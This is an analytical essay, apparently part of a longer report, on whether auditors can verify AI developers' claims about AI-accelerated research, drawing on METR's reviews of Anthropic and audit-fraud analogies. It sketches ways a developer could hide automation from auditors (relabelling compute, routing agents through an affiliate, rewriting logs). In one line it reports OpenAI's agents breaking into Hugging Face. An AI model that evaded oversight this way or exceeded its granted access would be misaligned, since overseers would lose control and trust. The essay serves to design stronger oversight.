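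Anthropic's August judgement compares its research with the same research done without AI, while its framework compares progress with the 2018–2024 pace. Suppose other improvements, such as more computing, have made progress 1.3 times as fast as in 2018–2024, and AI makes it another 1.6 times as fast. Progress is then 2.08 times the 2018–2024 pace. If the framework counts progress from every cause, Anthropic would have crossed the twofold threshold while truthfully reporting less than twofold acceleration from AI.

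Anthropic and OpenAI also define success differently. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, as judged by another copy of Claude, counting only sessions that clearly succeeded without needing corrections. OpenAI's successful tasks include those in which a researcher intervened. Suppose agents attempt 100 long tasks, finish 40 alone, finish 45 with help and fail at 15. The success rate is about 40 per cent under Anthropic's definition and 85 per cent under OpenAI's. Many of the 45 tasks finished with help could also count as work that AI "leads", since AL4 allows a person to correct the AI's course.

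OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each researcher, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A single agent left on for 24 hours therefore counts as three agent-workdays. The figure does not measure how much useful work the agent did in that time, so it does not show that each researcher gained the equivalent of three extra colleagues.

OpenAI also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces). The finding may be right, but token counts are a poor way to establish it because they give little weight to planning. A decision to cancel a project takes one line, while the code for the project takes thousands.

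Computing figures can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and computing allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved other experiments onto most of the freed chips, so the total hardly changed. An outsider who saw only the total would have missed the restriction, while one who saw only the figure for Astra-class models might have thought research had slowed sharply.

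An outsider who checks whether these figures agree therefore first has to allow for differences in scope, baseline and definition. A dishonest developer could cite the same differences as plausible excuses for figures that don't agree.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report and published its findings in May. It agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence for it was inadequate.

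The evidence was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration. They received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff.

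The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but following up only the worrying answers can still bias a survey. If any of the other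 11 had said no because they misread the question, Anthropic would not have found out.

METR also thought the wording could encourage reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use the results in "ruling out" a higher risk level, and it put the main question under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". The sample was also small. If 15 randomly chosen staff all answer "unlikely", up to about 18 per cent of all staff could still disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. METR's own trials had made it doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, and a larger sample would not fix that problem.

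Its broader objection was that research can accelerate dramatically before AI automates all of it. By the formula above, if people do only the 10 per cent of the work that sets direction and AI makes the rest almost instant, research goes nearly ten times as fast. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher could not rule out such a speedup.

METR found Anthropic's summaries generally consistent with the underlying material it received, but Anthropic had supplied both the summaries and the material. METR agreed that the risk was low largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic: its own tests of the model, and months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. For future reports, METR recommended larger and more neutral surveys, a survey option for chances below 1 per cent, and data on algorithmic efficiency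 and research spending. These data overlap with the metrics of Chan and colleagues.

Anthropic was allowed to redact sensitive information from the review and to veto its publication. It did neither, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of a risk report, had not requested one for the August report that contained the less-than-twofold judgement.

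Outside evaluators may get to check developers' claims more closely. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Anthropic repeated its plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

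## What the audit record implies for checks on AI developers

Suppose a developer wants to hide how much of its research is now done by AI systems. In one quarter it uses 100 units of computing, including 25 for internal inference. It reports only 10 units as internal inference and counts the other 15 as computing that serves customers. Those customers pay it $3 billion that quarter.

| Use of computing | True | Reported |
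|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 40 |
| Experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Internal inference | 25 | 10 |
| Customers | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Internal inference ÷ customers' use | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Revenue per unit of customer computing | $200m | $100m |

The total still matches the power company's meter and the chip suppliers' invoices, as WorldCom's totals balanced after managers recorded costs as assets. But the reported ratio of internal inference to customer use, which Chan and colleagues suggest as a sign of automation, is a fifth of its true value.

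The only trace of the false split is that revenue per unit of customer computing appears to have halved since last quarter, provided last quarter's figures were accurate. The developer could explain that it had cut prices, served more free users, or launched a model that uses more computing for each answer, and any of these could be true. If it had relabelled its computing from its first report onwards, an outsider would have no accurate earlier ratio to compare with.

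The auditor could settle the matter by checking the source records. The developer's job records show which account started each job, and its bills show how much customers used. Cloud companies that resell its models keep their own counts, which the developer can't rewrite. If bills and free use account for only 15 units, the other 15 need an explanation. A developer more careful about hiding its research use might run its research agents through an affiliated company that pays like any customer, so the auditor would also have to find out who the largest customers are.

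This example is an inference from accounting frauds, as are the ranking and the tests of remedies below.

### Ranking the cross-checks

The standards used earlier for a retailer's figures also work for an AI developer's figures: who records the figure, how hard it is to falsify, and how closely it is tied to the thing being checked. The order below, from strongest to weakest, is a matter of judgement.

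| Figure | Who records it | What it takes to falsify it | Link to AI research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | Outside testers can repeat them | Training on the test questions, or holding back the best model | Fairly tight for progress, but does not show the cause |
| Total computing | Chip, cloud and power suppliers | Help from a supplier, or a hidden data centre | Very loose |
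| Research staff | The developer, with payroll and tax records behind it | Moving people to another job category | Loose, and can point either way |
| Test scores of unreleased models | The developer | Leaving a model out | Fairly tight for progress |
| Split of computing | The developer | Changing a label | Moderate |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | The developer | Steering the questions or the follow-up | Direct, but people judge it badly |

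As with the furniture chain's orders, the developer itself keeps most of the figures closest to the quantity being checked. The test scores of released models are an exception, but a developer can make its pace look slower by delaying a release, without falsifying any score. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 times its earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

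### METR's check of Anthropic

METR compared most of these figures from inside a developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

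METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

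The comparison was therefore useful for ruling out one explanation but much less useful for producing a number. Staff estimates did not narrow the range. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is about six times the change in the models' pace, but both figures could have been reported honestly, because speeding up people's own tasks speeds up research as a whole by less.

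METR also learned more from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report than any comparison of published figures could have shown. The public version gave only an upper limit of two for the acceleration, but the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, whereas the public limit would also have been consistent with 1.1.

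In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

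Anthropic gave METR the material for this criticism, which is some evidence of good faith, but it also means that METR was largely checking the developer's own data for consistency. An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), acknowledged that METR's practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### How much a loose link can hide

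WorldCom's managers had to calculate each false entry to produce the cost ratio that analysts expected. A developer making false claims about AI acceleration may not need to be as careful, because nobody knows how much acceleration a given amount of computing and research labour should produce.

Economists disagree about how far computing and thinking can replace each other. Among the work that Chan and colleagues cite, Whitfill and Wu argue that frontier experiments need both, so more of one is of limited use without the other. Eth and Davidson explore whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster. Thomas Kwa of METR modelled what the growth in Anthropic's code implies for its researchers, and noted that colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

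A standard formula shows how much depends on this. Let computing and labour both start at 1, with equal weight:

research output = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/e

Here e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At e = 1 the formula becomes the square root of computing times labour. Suppose AI multiplies the developer's effective research labour by ten while its computing stays the same.

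| Elasticity of substitution (e) | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 |

If the true acceleration is 3.2, the developer can report 1.8 and still publish accurate figures for computing and staff. An outsider could object only by showing that e is 1 rather than 0.5, which is the point in dispute. In an auditor's terms, the expectation is so imprecise that the tolerable difference has to be very large. The developer could make up the number without adjusting any other record to fit.

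### Where the comparison with auditing fails

A developer is in some ways harder to check than a company's accounts. False profit stays on the balance sheet, but computing is used up, so relabelling it in one quarter leaves no false balance to carry into the next.

Progress does accumulate, however. If a developer advances at twice the old pace for two years but reports 1.2 times, its models will embody four years of progress at the old pace, while its reports imply only 2.4. Outsiders could eventually notice the gap if the developer releases the models, but by then the acceleration they wanted to detect will already have happened.

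No accounting rule defines internal inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the developer has to run the model to train it. One developer could count that computing as training and another could count it as inference. Until someone sets a definition, a developer can move a good deal of computing between categories without stating anything false.

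There is also little to compare a developer with. METR had about a year of data on the faster period, and only a few companies build comparable models. When it included other developers' models, its estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. An auditor who could compare dozens of similar furniture chains could probably have settled a question like that.

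Other differences help the checker. AI research needs chips, buildings and electricity, all of which outsiders supply or can see. It also leaves far more records than a coffee sale does. A job on a computing cluster normally has a start time, an account, some code and an output. Chan and colleagues point out that logs can make an AI system's work easier to audit than a person's.

But Madoff's two programmers could produce years of consistent trading records, and an AI developer has much better tools for doing so. Logs are therefore strong evidence only if the developer could not have written them afterwards. To help ensure this, the developer could give the auditor a short code computed from the log's contents every day. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so the auditor could detect rewritten records. This would not prevent the developer from attaching a false label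 when a job starts.

### Testing the remedies on the relabelled computing

**Random samples.** Half of the computing that the invented developer labels as customers' use is falsely labeled. An auditor who picks ten units of it at random and tries to trace each one to a real customer has about one chance in a thousand of missing the fraud. The sample has to come from a list that adds up to the total on the suppliers' records, or the developer could leave the falsely labeled jobs off the list. The developer's records also have to be final before the draw, or it could forge records for the units that were picked, as Equity Funding did.

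Sampling would also make the volume of logs manageable, because people can check a few dozen well-chosen jobs themselves. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. They said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

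If the auditor wrote to the cloud company or the power company, it would confirm the total of 100 units but not the split. Writing to these companies would be much more useful if the developer had hidden a whole data centre. To test the split, the auditor should write to the companies that resell the developer's models and to its largest customers. The replies must go directly to the auditor, as Satyam's bank letters showed.

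The auditor can announce its letters to resellers but should not disclose which jobs it will select or which ratios it will calculate. An evaluator that must request each record from the developer reveals what it is checking. Broad access avoids most of this problem, although the developer can presumably see which files the evaluator opens on its systems.

Staff interviews could expose false labels, which are hard to defend in conversation. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who have to answer without AI help. They designed this to test whether staff understand the work that AI does for them, but the same interview could also establish whether a job served a customer, provided the auditor chooses whom to question.

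OpenAI's current arrangements fall short of that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. WorldCom's auditors also had signed statements from management, and they still missed the fraud.

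**Protected reporting.** Relabelling 15 units a quarter would probably require several engineers and finance staff to know about it, and any of them could tell an evaluator if that were safe. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would weaken this remedy whoever is right about the dismissals, because the remedy depends on staff being willing to speak.

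Cost is a weak objection, because even the most thorough audits might cost several million dollars a year, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. A stronger objection is confidentiality, since publishing what drives the acceleration could give competitors what Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called "a roadmap for others to go faster" in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

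### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. It covers safety and security claims in general and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column below applies these levels to the relabelled computing, which is not one of the paper's examples.

| Level | Length | Access to computing records | Likely result for the relabelled computing |
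|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Little or none | The auditor takes the split on trust |
| AAL-2 | Months | Allocation records and samples of logs | The auditor finds careless errors but assumes the company is not deceiving it |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed computing accounts, with cryptographic proof of origin | The auditor probably finds it, if the accounts are sound |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | The auditor should find even small hidden jobs |

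Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels can detect errors but are less likely to detect fraud. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic look closest to AAL-2. A developer that deliberately relabelled its computing could therefore expect to pass the best audit now available, unless an employee talked or the auditor happened to trace the right jobs.

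### Who could do the checking

Anthropic and OpenAI each promised in September to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, and Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the acceleration study. In that study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

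METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The limit on customer data is reasonable for the content of conversations, but if it also covers accounts and bills, METR can't see the records that would distinguish customers' use from the developer's own. An auditor could work with anonymous account numbers and amounts, and ask a separate firm bound to secrecy to confirm that a small random sample of the accounts belong to real customers.

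On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. Their work covers the alignment of models and the safeguards and monitoring around them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announced work includes no check on research acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access does not meet the September promise. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because readers of an audit need to know which records the auditor did not see.

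Both developers choose their own evaluators, whose independence remains unsettled. METR takes no payment from them, though it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and also runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic compares its system to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But those inspectors answer to the regulator, and a bank can't decline to renew their contract.

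The White House accord of late September does little to change this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and as quoted by CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and when CNBC reported on it, it was still unsettled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to.

Brundage and colleagues would instead set up a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Without such a rule, a company can present missing evidence as a clean result, as Wirecard did with KPMG's report.
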